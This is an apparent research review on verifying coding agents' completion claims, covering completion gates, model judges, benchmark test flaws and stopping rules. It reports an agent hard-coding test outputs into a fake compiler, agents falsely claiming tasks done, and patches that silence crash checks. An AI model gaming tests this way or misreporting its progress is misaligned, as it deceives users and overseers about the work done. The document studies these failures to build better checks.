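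A sample this small can show a large average effect, but it can't reliably detect a small one. The 95% interval for DeepSeek's loss runs from about 18 to 69 points, which is good evidence that a cutoff tuned on one model can seriously hurt another's performance. Over all 19 issues, the restart changed Luna's success rate by −0.21 points, with an interval from −4.21 to +2.53, so it's unclear whether the restart helped or hurt. The test also covers only one library and a simple timer, not a trained monitor such as FailFast-RestartSmart, which predicts failure from the early part of a run.

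Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the value of continuing much more closely. They took 47 failed runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified and resumed the agent from different steps of each, an average of 331 times per run. In 30 of the runs, there was a step where a fresh start seemed at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They then restarted the agent 240 times with the budget left at those steps, and 39% of the restarts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The 26% is probably a little low because they used the same estimates to choose where to restart.

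So restarts can help when the harness has a reliable estimate of a run's chance of success, but running hundreds of trial continuations to get one is impractical for a live monitor. Shen and colleagues tried a less demanding method, in which four AI judges marked the first mistake in each run. They calculated that restarting there would lower success by 3 to 8 points, partly because the two newest judges also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

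### The arithmetic of a completion gate

A completion gate can make two kinds of error: accepting defective work and refusing correct work. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) argue in *Bounded Loops* that developers must report the rates of both, since a gate that refuses everything never accepts defective work. The two rates alone don't determine how often a verdict is right, because that also depends on what fraction of the agent's completion claims are true.

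In an example with invented numbers, agents claim to have finished 100 tasks, and 80 of the claims are true. The gate catches 75% of the unfinished tasks and wrongly refuses 10% of the finished ones.

| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Finished** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **Unfinished** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Without the gate, 20% of the work that users receive is unfinished. With it, 5 of the 77 accepted tasks, about 6.5%, are unfinished. But 8 of the 23 refusals, about 35%, are wrong.

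The next table keeps the same gate and changes only the share of true claims. The first row uses 43%, because Zeng and colleagues found that 57% of clean completion claims were wrong.

| Claims that are true | Unfinished work among accepted tasks | Refusals that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 43% | 26.9% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 6.5% | 34.8% |
| 95% | 1.4% | 71.7% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 93.0% |

Once more than about 88% of claims are true, most refusals are wrong. A gate that works well with a weak agent can therefore become mostly a nuisance after a switch to a better model, even though the gate's error rates haven't changed.

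*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) reports an extreme example of false alarms. Nguyen and Tran ran a rule-based checker alongside a multi-agent system without letting the checker block anything. It would have refused 518 of 2,044 cases, and only 2 of those refusals would have been right. Based on these figures, they kept the checker advisory, although the figures come from the system's own records and no one independently reviewed the cases.

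Under a general rule in *Odds Law* (2026), a gate multiplies the odds that work is finished by the share of finished work it accepts, divided by the share of unfinished work it accepts. In the example, this factor is 90% / 25% = 3.6, which raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 14.4 to 1. Wrong acceptances affect the quality of accepted work more than wrong refusals do here. Eliminating wrong refusals would raise the factor only to 4, while halving the share of unfinished work accepted would double it to 7.2.

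The agent's response to a refusal also affects the result. If it completes 5 of the 15 unfinished tasks and breaks 1 of the 8 finished ones, the refusals yield a net gain of four finished tasks. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) also subtracts losses from gains when it evaluates retried answers to questions. There, replacing every flagged answer with a second attempt gained only 8 correct answers out of 1,319, which was not statistically significant.

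An agent might also resubmit its work unchanged. If the gate is a model whose verdict varies between readings, a second review of the 23 refused tasks would let through about 4 more unfinished tasks and 7 more finished ones. This would raise the unfinished share of accepted work from 6.5% to about 10%. A script that always gives the same verdict on the same code avoids this problem.

The example also assumes that the gate's error rates are the same for every task, which is unlikely. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) lets the chance of a false acceptance vary by case, since a gate may tend to miss the same errors that the agent tends to make. If the agent and the gate both overlook that the rate limit must hold across processes, further reviews by the same gate will keep missing the error.

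Wrong refusals can cluster too. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models had written to check agents' tasks. Between 88% and 96% of the wrong refusals came from programs that rejected every submission for their task, right or wrong. A 10% refusal rate could therefore mean that the gate works on most tasks but makes a few impossible to pass.

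## Completion claims and checks compared with stricter standards

The error rates in the completion-gate example were invented. Researchers measure real ones by comparing a verdict of "finished" from an agent, a test suite or a model with a stricter standard. This may be the true state of the environment, tests the agent never saw or the judgement of a project's maintainers. These standards also contain errors, and some of the measured rates depend heavily on them.

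### Agents' reports of their own progress

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether language models can report what stage a task has reached. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer with a telecom or retail problem. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags:

- **NEEDS_INFO:** the agent is still gathering information.
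- **READY:** the agent is about to act but has changed nothing yet.
- **POST_OBS:** something has changed, but the task isn't done.
- **COMPLETED:** nothing remains to be done.

To find the true stage, they replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state before looking at the tag, so the agent's own account did not influence the answer. In one telecom run without tags, the agent declared the task done when the customer's connection measured 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200.

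These are customer-service tasks, and a second set of scripted tasks covers scheduling and support. The rates may not apply to coding agents, which can run tests before they report.

Wang and colleagues tested deployments, each a model with a particular serving configuration. Four of the eleven deployments that ran all the telecom tasks usually left the tag out. The table shows how often four of the other seven named the right stage.

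| Deployment | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.5 | 90.6–99.4% | 5.8–11.5% | 87.3–88.9% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| gpt-6-astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The last two rows exclude the effect of a formatting problem. Each model put the tag inside a JSON wrapper some or all of the time, and the original parser rejected it. Under strict parsing, gpt-6-astra scored 0% at every stage. A harness that waited for the exact marker would have missed all of that model's reports, including the correct ones.

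Most mid-task errors were tags for a stage that the task had already passed, so they wouldn't have ended a run early. Among the five deployments that did worst mid-task, 10% to 18% of the well-formed but wrong mid-task tags were COMPLETED, which made them false acceptances. For gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.5, these false acceptances made up roughly 9% to 17% of all mid-task tags.

Some newer models made the opposite error and tagged finished tasks as unfinished. gpt-6-astra, gemini-3.8-flash and claude-opus-5 named the right stage in 74% to 100% of mid-task reports, but in only 48% to 64% of reports after completion. Every wrong tag they gave after completion named an earlier stage, so a harness that relied on the tag would have kept them working on a finished task. Some of these errors may come from how the models interpreted the word "completed". Some tasks end when the agent transfers the customer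 to a human, and a model might not count that as completion because the customer's problem is still unsolved.

In the scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took an unfinished task, removed a tool the agent needed for the next step and assigned that step to another system. Across nine deployments, the share of reports claiming completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to being finished. A coding agent that loses access to a database might similarly report success when it should hand the task back. But the experiment made both changes at once, and a model could reasonably think its own part was done if another system had taken over the rest.

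Wang and colleagues also ran eight deployments through 12 scripted scenarios, six times each, under two rules for ending a run. Under the first, the run ended when the agent replied without a tool call, as in most coding harnesses. Under the second, the agent also had to report its stage with a marker. The task completion rate was 13.0 percentage points lower with markers (95% interval 7.1 to 19.4).

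False claims of completion probably explain little of that difference, because they ended only 1.6% of the marker runs, while missing markers ended 22.7%. Wang and colleagues caution that these counts don't show what caused the lower success rate, since the agents in the marker version also had extra instructions. The result still suggests that requiring an explicit completion report can add a way for runs to fail.

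### Tests that accept too much

A test suite doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work, but it may cover only part of the request. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the requested work can be missing when the test suite passes. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a whole program from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel.

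The agent can run a visible test suite while it works, and each of those tests covers one feature. A hidden suite combines the same features. For a database, the visible tests separately check whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test might do all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so a complete program should pass both suites. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap

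Δ = *s*ᵥᵢₛ − *s*ₕᵢ𝒹

where *s*ᵥᵢₛ is the share of visible tests that the program passes and *s*ₕᵢ𝒹 is the share of hidden tests.

In most settings, agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under all three search methods tested. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find columns from a joined table.

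The most extreme case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler in favour of the lookup table.

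Zhao and colleagues call the difference a reward hacking gap, meaning that the agent raised its score without meeting the real goal. However, they found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. The gap also includes work that the agent couldn't do. When they added combination tests to the visible suite, the gap on one database task fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agent could do much of the missing work once a test revealed it. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. A better completion gate would help most with cases like the database task.

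Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21).

Even a large test suite can leave out a whole kind of requirement. Another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 built under continuous human supervision, passed an established suite of more than 900 C programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features. Most of its failures came from invalid programs, which a compiler should reject, such as one with a "break" statement outside any loop. The established suite contains only valid programs, so it couldn't reveal this problem. Similarly, the tests in the first rate-limiting run covered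 customer requests but never the health check.

The agent can't reliably fill such gaps by reviewing its own work. In an earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues, agents tried to speed up short pieces of code for graphics processors. In 78.5% of cases, the code ran faster in an isolated test but brought no improvement in a full program. Asking the model to look for such exploits after each apparent improvement reduced this rate to 59.1%. On a second benchmark, of optimization problems, the same kind of review increased the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

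Hidden tests can also accept code that a project wouldn't want. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 agent-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them into the project. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them.

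Dividing an agent's merge rate by that 68% adjusts for how strict and inconsistent such reviews are. If maintainers would merge 34% of an agent's patches, for instance, its adjusted score is 50%. On average, agents' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points below their scores on the benchmark's tests, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment.

Only some of this difference represents unfinished work. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, but they rejected others for poor style. The agents also had only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would normally receive. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most recent, so the figures don't describe current agents.

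A test can also miss that a patch hides a bug without fixing it. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to operating-system kernel crashes, describes agent patches that return from a function early and so avoid the check that reported the crash, leaving its cause in place. A gate that only tried to reproduce the crash would accept such a patch.

### Tests that reject too much

Tests can also require behavior that the task description doesn't specify. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the audited tasks.

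In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show variable types in its diagrams. The tests imported a function named get_annotation, which the original developer had written but the task description didn't mention. A correct solution with a different function name would fail before the tests checked its behaviour.

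In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked behaviour missing from the description. The original repair for one SymPy task had fixed three separate problems with the same function. The task description covered only one, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks that OpenAI selected, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full benchmark. It is the share of those tasks that are faulty, not the rate at which tests reject correct patches. As part of their review, the maintainers did a small check of that rate. They examined 31 patches that had failed the tests, across 27 issues, and found an acceptable patch for only one issue.

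The two findings can both be right. Faulty tests cause a small share of failures when an agent fails many ordinary tasks, and a larger share once it has solved the ordinary ones. At the time of the audit, the best score was 80.9%, so the best model failed about 95 tasks. As many as 82 of those could have had serious flaws. The same problem might affect Jain and Vedam's experiments on SymPy issues that almost no run solved, since no recovery method can help with a test that rejects correct solutions.

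Some models pass the faulty tests because they have seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't mention, but the model had learned in training that Django, a framework for building websites, introduced it in version 4.1. A model that hadn't learned this could do everything the user asked and still fail the tests.

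OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents and a researcher then judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the public tasks) to be broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task separately and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

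The faults included tests that were too strict, requirements missing from the task description and misleading instructions. The audit also found tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

The scores suggest that false acceptances are common on the broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of its tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if they passed all the others. They may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the tests may have been too weak to detect missing work. In each case, a pass on a broken task is weak evidence that the agent did what the user asked.

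### Models that judge a patch by reading it

Where no suitable tests exist, a developer may ask a second model whether the work is complete. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) measured the false-positive and false-negative rates of such judges. Li collected patches from 35 coding agents on the same 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents all ran in mini-SWE-agent, with different models and settings. Each judge saw only the issue and the patch, and could not run the code. Li compared the judges' verdicts with the benchmark's test results.

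| Judge | Defective patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

The figures are medians across the agents. GPT-6 Sol rejected more correct patches than the other two judges, but it was better at distinguishing correct patches from defective ones. It accepted about 78% of correct patches and 40% of defective ones, a difference of 38 percentage points. The difference for the other two judges was 21 to 25 points.

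A gate with GPT-6 Sol's error rates would do much worse than the invented gate. If 80 of 100 completion claims are true, the first gate would reduce the unfinished share of accepted work from 20% to about 11%, and about 60% of the claims it refused would be true. If only 43 claims are true, it would reduce the unfinished share from 57% to about 41%, and about 22% of the claims it refused would be true.

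Li expected judges to be easier to mislead if they also read the agent's closing message. He added the message to randomly chosen prompts and detected no increase in false acceptances. This is weak reassurance for gates that read the agent's conversation, because his judges already accepted so many defective patches without the message.

The judges accepted more defective patches from stronger agents than from weaker ones, even when Li compared patches for the same task. He later found the same pattern in eight configurations of another harness, OpenHands. Strong agents may write more convincing mistakes. Another possible explanation is faulty tests like those OpenAI found. If a task's tests reject correct solutions, a strong agent's "failed" patch is more likely to be correct than a weak agent's, and the judge may be right to accept it. Li notes that independent human review of the patches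 is still pending.

Either way, a developer can't measure a judge's errors on one agent and assume that they apply to the next. The usual correction estimates the true success rate as

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

where *q* is the share of all patches that the judge accepts, *f* is its acceptance rate for defective patches and *s* is its acceptance rate for correct ones. With Gemini 3.5 Flash's median rates, *s* − *f* is about 0.25. If the judge starts accepting one percentage point more patches only because its errors have changed, the estimated success rate rises by four points. When Li applied error rates from an old version of an agent to its successor, the average error in the comparison between versions grew from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

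*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* reports better results for a judge of kernel repairs. The judge agreed with earlier manual comparisons in about 90% of cases and had an F1 score of 83%. F1 combines the share of accepted patches that are correct with the share of correct patches that are accepted. These figures don't show how many of the errors were false acceptances and how many were false rejections. If all were false acceptances, the judge accepted about 13% of bad patches. If all were false rejections, it rejected about 29% of good ones.

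### Checklists and test results as evidence for a judge

Judges often miss unfinished work because a patch shows only what the agent changed. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 154 runs of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench tasks. 101 of the resulting submissions failed the hidden tests, and the main problem in 76 of those was an omission, such as a missing case or check.

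In one example, an issue asked whether Django should reject values other than True and False in a certain database filter. The agent added a test and a condition that rejected any value not in the list (True, False). The patch changed the right place and looked complete. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the filter still accepted 1 and the hidden test failed.

Guo and colleagues gave submissions like this to six reviewer models, which could accept, reject or answer "uncertain". When Llama-3.1-8B saw only the patch, it accepted all nine omissions in a small set of Django tasks. It also accepted 64 of 137 submissions that contained no code changes, all of which a one-line script could have rejected.

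The researchers then organized the evidence into a kind of checklist containing the changed code, the task's requirements and a model's unverified suggestions about what might be missing. In another condition, the reviewer also received the result of the benchmark's official tests. The table gives both rates on 122 submissions that the researchers hadn't used to choose the format.

| Reviewer | Checklist: defective rejected | Checklist: correct rejected | Official tests: defective rejected | Official tests: correct rejected |
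| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With the unchecked list, the reviewers rejected correct submissions almost as often as defective ones. The two rejection rates never differed by more than 10 percentage points, and random guessing would give a difference of zero. The checklist made the reviewers more likely to reject submissions without making them much better at finding real faults.

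A checklist can help if it names the actual omission. Guo and colleagues removed one branch of logic from each of 15 correct patches. Telling the reviewing models what was missing raised the detection rate from 53% to 100% for GPT-4.1 and from 7% to 100% for Llama-8B. But in a real task, someone has to identify the missing item first, and a model that writes the checklist may overlook it, as with OpenDev's to-do list.

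Longer instructions can also make a judge too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on three sets of small programming problems. The models often rejected correct code even when the prompt asked for a simple verdict, and more often when the prompt was more elaborate. Some models also accepted a notable share of faulty programs on some benchmarks.

In Guo and colleagues' table, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 separated good work from bad about as well as Qwen3-235B did with the same checklist, even though they come from the same company as the GPT-5.4 agent they reviewed. The table therefore doesn't show that a judge from a different model family is necessarily better, but it also doesn't isolate family from other differences between the models. Larger reviewers weren't consistently better than smaller ones.

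Seeing the official test results improved both rates for five of the six reviewers. This partly measures whether a reviewer can read the results, because the same tests determined which answer counted as correct. Even with the results, Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of the correct submissions. In a separate set of runs, the smallest model sometimes rejected a patch because of a supposedly failed test when the evidence showed that the test had passed. A harness should therefore act directly on a clear test result, without asking a model to interpret it.

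In ordinary use, nobody has the official tests. Guo and colleagues built a more realistic gate that works in four stages:

1. It rejects a submission with no code changes.
2. It rejects a patch that causes a new error in automatic code analysis.
3. A model writes a test for the requested behaviour. The gate keeps the test only if it fails on the original code because that behaviour is missing. If the patched code then passes, the gate accepts the patch, and if it fails, the gate rejects it.
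4. If no usable test results, Llama-8B reviews the submission and may answer "uncertain".

The published rates imply the following results for 121 GPT-5.4 submissions.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Uncertain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Correct** | 4 | 21 | 7 | 32 |
| **Defective** | 15 | 68 | 6 | 89 |
| **Total** | 19 | 89 | 13 | 121 |

The gate rejected 76% of the defective submissions, but also 66% of the correct ones, so its verdicts gave almost no indication of whether a submission was correct. Of the submissions it accepted, 21% were correct, compared with 26% of all submissions, and 76% of those it rejected were defective, compared with 74% overall. These figures are imprecise because only 32 submissions were correct, but the gate would be hard to justify in practice. It did somewhat better on 59 runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it rejected 80% of defective submissions but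 still rejected 67% of correct ones.

The weak final reviewer caused 19 of the 21 wrong rejections, so a better model at that stage might help. Some of the generated tests demanded too much and others checked too little, like the human-written tests in OpenAI's audits. Of the patches that failed a generated test, 82% were defective, compared with about 70% of all submissions that changed any code. Only 30% of the patches that passed were correct, which was no higher than the share before testing.

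## Replayed runs: what happens after the agent's own tests pass

Coding agents often write a correct patch early and then keep working. Cim and colleagues found that in runs that reached a correct patch, the agent's first edit to the source code was correct 38% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. A harness can't stop the run at that point because only the hidden tests show that the patch is correct. But it can detect when the agent's own tests pass, and could stop the run then.

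Stopping an agent once its own tests pass may save money or cut off useful work, depending on what the agent would have done next. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured this at Huawei in about 6,000 runs of eight open models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All eight ran in mini-SWE-agent. The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, also ran in SWE-agent, a more elaborate harness that has its own file viewer and editor and asks the agent to review its work before submitting.

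### Replaying a run and pricing each step

The method has five steps:

1. The agent works on a task as usual, and the harness records every command.
2. The researchers restore the project's original code in an isolated environment and execute the recorded commands in order, without calling the model. They save the patch after each command. (In newer runs, they saved the patches while the agent was working.)
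3. They run the hidden tests on each distinct patch.
4. They calculate what the run had cost up to each command.
5. For a given stopping rule, they find the command at which it would have ended the run. They then compare the patch and the cost at that point with those at the end of the same run.

A rule that only ends runs can be tested on replayed runs because it doesn't affect anything that happens before it ends the run. Testing a monitor that warns the agent or changes its instructions requires new runs, since the agent might act differently in response.

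Comparing two endings of the same run also removes most of the random variation. To detect a change of 2 percentage points in Qwen3.6-27B's resolution rate in mini-SWE-agent, Yang and colleagues would need 56 tasks with this method, but about 1,200 with separate runs, which is more than twice as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. To check the replays, they compared the final patches with the recorded ones, and 4,009 of 4,012 matched. This is good evidence that the replays were accurate, although it doesn't verify every intermediate patch.

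The price of a run depends on three kinds of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The server can reuse its earlier work on the part of the conversation it has already processed, so those cached tokens are cheaper. Taking a new input token as the unit, the main analysis uses

cost = new input tokens + 0.1 × cached input tokens + 4 × output tokens

summed over all calls so far. A call with 1,000 new input tokens, 19,000 cached ones and 300 output tokens costs 1,000 + 1,900 + 1,200 = 4,100 units. Ending a run early avoids all later calls, which is where most of the potential savings are. In *TurnCost* (2026), an analysis of coding agents' costs, the number of turns accounts for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, and the size of the tool outputs for only 4%.

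### Two stopping rules on one run

For these rules, a self-test is a command that runs the project's tests with a standard test program, such as pytest, after the agent has changed some code. It passes if the output reports passed tests and no failures. Yang and colleagues tested two main rules:

- **First pass:** submit the current patch as soon as a self-test passes.
- **Twice passed:** submit the current patch when a self-test passes and the previous passing self-test was on exactly the same patch.

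The following invented run applies them to the rate-limiting task.

| Step | Agent's action | Patch | Self-test | Hidden tests | Cost so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | Reads the code and adds a counter in memory | A | – | Fail | 35% |
| 6 | Runs the project's tests | A | Pass | Fail | 40% |
| 7 | Moves the counter to the shared database and exempts the health check | B | – | Pass | 50% |
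| 8 | Runs the tests | B | Pass | Pass | 56% |
| 9 | Rereads its changes | B | – | Pass | 63% |
| 10 | Runs the tests again | B | Pass | Pass | 70% |
| 11–14 | Writes and deletes another test script, then submits | B | – | Pass | 100% |

The first-pass rule ends the run at step 6. This saves 60% of the cost but submits patch A, which doesn't enforce the limit across processes. The twice-passed rule doesn't end the run at step 8, because the previous pass was on patch A. It ends the run at step 10, which saves 30% of the cost and submits the same correct patch as the full run.

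The twice-passed rule can also submit a wrong patch. If the agent had rerun the tests on patch A before moving the counter, the rule would have ended the run with half the requirements unmet.

### What the rules saved

When Qwen3.6-27B ran in mini-SWE-agent, one of its own tests passed in 60% of runs. In those runs, it then issued 18 more commands, mostly to run more tests, write test scripts and clean up. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, but in 80% to 87% of them the agent submitted the patch it already had when the test passed.

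Yang and colleagues designed the rules on one set of runs and tested them on others. These are the results of the twice-passed rule for this model and harness.

| Runs | Number | Cost saved | Change in resolution rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used to design the rules | 712 | 17.5% | +0.7 points |
| New tasks from the same two projects | 230 | 23.1% | −1.7 points |
| Tasks from seven other projects | 156 | 17.6% | −1.3 points |
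| Replication: new runs on both sets of new tasks | 386 | 22.8% | −1.0 point |

The first-pass rule saved 24% to 31% but lowered the resolution rate by up to 3.9 points.

Before the replication, the researchers decided to call the twice-passed rule "non-inferior" (not meaningfully worse than letting the agent finish) only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in resolution lay above −2 points. The estimate was −1.0 points, but the interval extended below −2, so the replication establishes the savings but doesn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

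An earlier analysis of the same runs found no loss and passed the test, but it left out changes that the agent had staged (marked for inclusion in the project's next saved version). Some final patches therefore looked empty, which made stopping earlier seem safer than it was. The figures in the table are only partly corrected for this, because the scoring still omits newly created files and some staged changes.

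A passing self-test was also weak evidence that the patch was correct. The patch failed the hidden tests in about 30% of the runs that the rules would have ended. Even when the agent had run its copy of the test file that contained the hidden tests, 28% of its patches failed, possibly because that copy lacked the tests written for the repair.

Continuing after the agent's own tests passed rarely fixed a defective patch. In mini-SWE-agent, 25% to 34% of the runs with a passing self-test had a defective patch when the test first passed, but only 2% to 6% later reached a correct one. Most of the others would have ended with a wrong patch even without a stopping rule. Letting an agent continue therefore does little to complete missing work if its tests don't show that anything is missing.

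With perfect hindsight, a harness that could stop a run only when the agent's own tests passed would have cut this agent's cost by 25% without losing any successes. The twice-passed rule comes fairly close to that limit. A harness that could stop at any command would have cut the cost by 75%. About half of that 75% comes from ending successful runs as soon as the patch is correct, and the rest from abandoning hopeless runs at the start, which would require predicting failure early.

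All eight models are open, and the researchers turned off their extended reasoning where possible, so the savings may not carry over to the strongest commercial models. Cim and colleagues found termination lag in commercial models too, but they didn't test a stopping rule that a harness could use.

### How much quality a rule loses

Stopping early changes the outcome only if three things happen: the rule fires, the agent would have changed the patch afterwards, and that change would have turned a wrong patch into a correct one or the reverse. Yang and colleagues express this as

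Δ*Q* = −*r* × *u* × *δ*

- Δ*Q* is the change in the resolution rate.
- *r* is the share of runs in which the rule fires.
- *u* is the share of those runs in which the final patch differs from the one at the stopping point.
- *δ* is the net repair per change, which is the number of patches that the later work repairs minus the number it breaks, divided by the number of runs with a later change.

In SWE-agent, for example, the first-pass rule fired in about 90% of 386 runs, or roughly 347. The agent later changed its patch in about 150 of these. Most of the changes did not affect whether the patch passed the hidden tests, but 24 repaired wrong patches and 3 broke correct ones, so *δ* is 21/150, or 0.14. Stopping at the first pass would have lost a net 21 successes in 386 runs, or 5.4 percentage points.

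The next table gives the figures for the twice-passed rule. The second column is *r* × *u*, calculated from the published results.

| Agent | Rule fired and patch later changed | Net repair per change | Change in resolution rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent | 35% of runs | +0.08 | −2.8 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent | about 4% of runs | +0.07 | −0.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in mini-SWE-agent | about 5% of runs | −0.18 | +0.9 points |

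After the point where the rule would have stopped it, Qwen3.6-27B changed its patch in 40% of runs in SWE-agent and 10% in mini-SWE-agent. A change at that stage was about as useful in one harness as in the other. The 0.3-point loss is probably an underestimate, because it includes the runs the researchers used to design the rule.

The rule also saved much more in SWE-agent, 54.2% of the cost. A stricter version, which waited for four passes on the same patch, suited that harness better. It saved 35% on one set of tasks, where the resolution rate did not change, and 32% on the other, where the rate fell by 0.6 points.

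DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than it repaired after its tests had passed, so stopping it earlier improved the results. The twice-passed rule saved 13.5% and produced a net gain of about two successes. The first-pass rule saved 19.0% and produced a net gain of about four successes, or 1.7 points. These gains, from only 229 runs, are too small to conclude that this model's later work is generally harmful.

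A developer can measure *r*, *u* and the savings for a new agent from ordinary runs, but measuring *δ* requires hidden tests. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by using *δ* from other agents. For the twice-passed rule, the predicted change in resolution was off by 0.31 points on average, compared with 0.50 for the best simpler method. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the prediction failed for DeepSeek because its *δ* had the opposite sign.

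The rules had almost no effect on Qwen3-Coder, two Gemma-4 models and GLM-4.7-Flash, because the project's tests passed during at most 6% of their runs. Qwen3-Coder mostly checked its work with scripts it wrote itself. When the researchers also counted a script that ran without an error as a pass, Qwen3.6-27B lost 8.7 points with the first-pass rule and 5.7 with the twice-passed rule. A harness therefore needs to distinguish real tests from other commands.

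### Asking the agent or a fresh judge

The harness could ask the agent whether it's done instead of counting passes. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B this at its first passing self-test in 439 cases. It submitted in only 6% to 7% of them. Usually it issued its next test command without answering. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, its patch already passed the hidden tests. Stopping runs based on its answer changed the cost by less than 1%.

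Changing the instructions had little more effect. The standard prompt for mini-SWE-agent includes an instruction to test edge cases before finishing. When the researchers replaced that instruction with one to submit once the relevant tests passed, the cost fell by 8.4%.

They also tried a fresh judge, which was the same model without the conversation. It saw only the issue, the current patch, and the command and output of the passing test. The harness ended the run the first time the judge approved.

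| Method, on the same 386 runs | Cost saved | Change in resolution rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh judge | 14.0% | −0.5 points |
| Twice-passed rule | 20.8% | −0.5 points |

These results predate the scoring correction, so they are comparable with each other but not with the earlier table. The judge saved less because it was too cautious, rejecting 160 (59%) of the 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests. Li's judges, which read patches without test results, mostly made the opposite error, accepting many defective ones. A model's verdict seems to depend heavily on the information and prompt the harness gives it, whereas the counting rule needs no further model calls.

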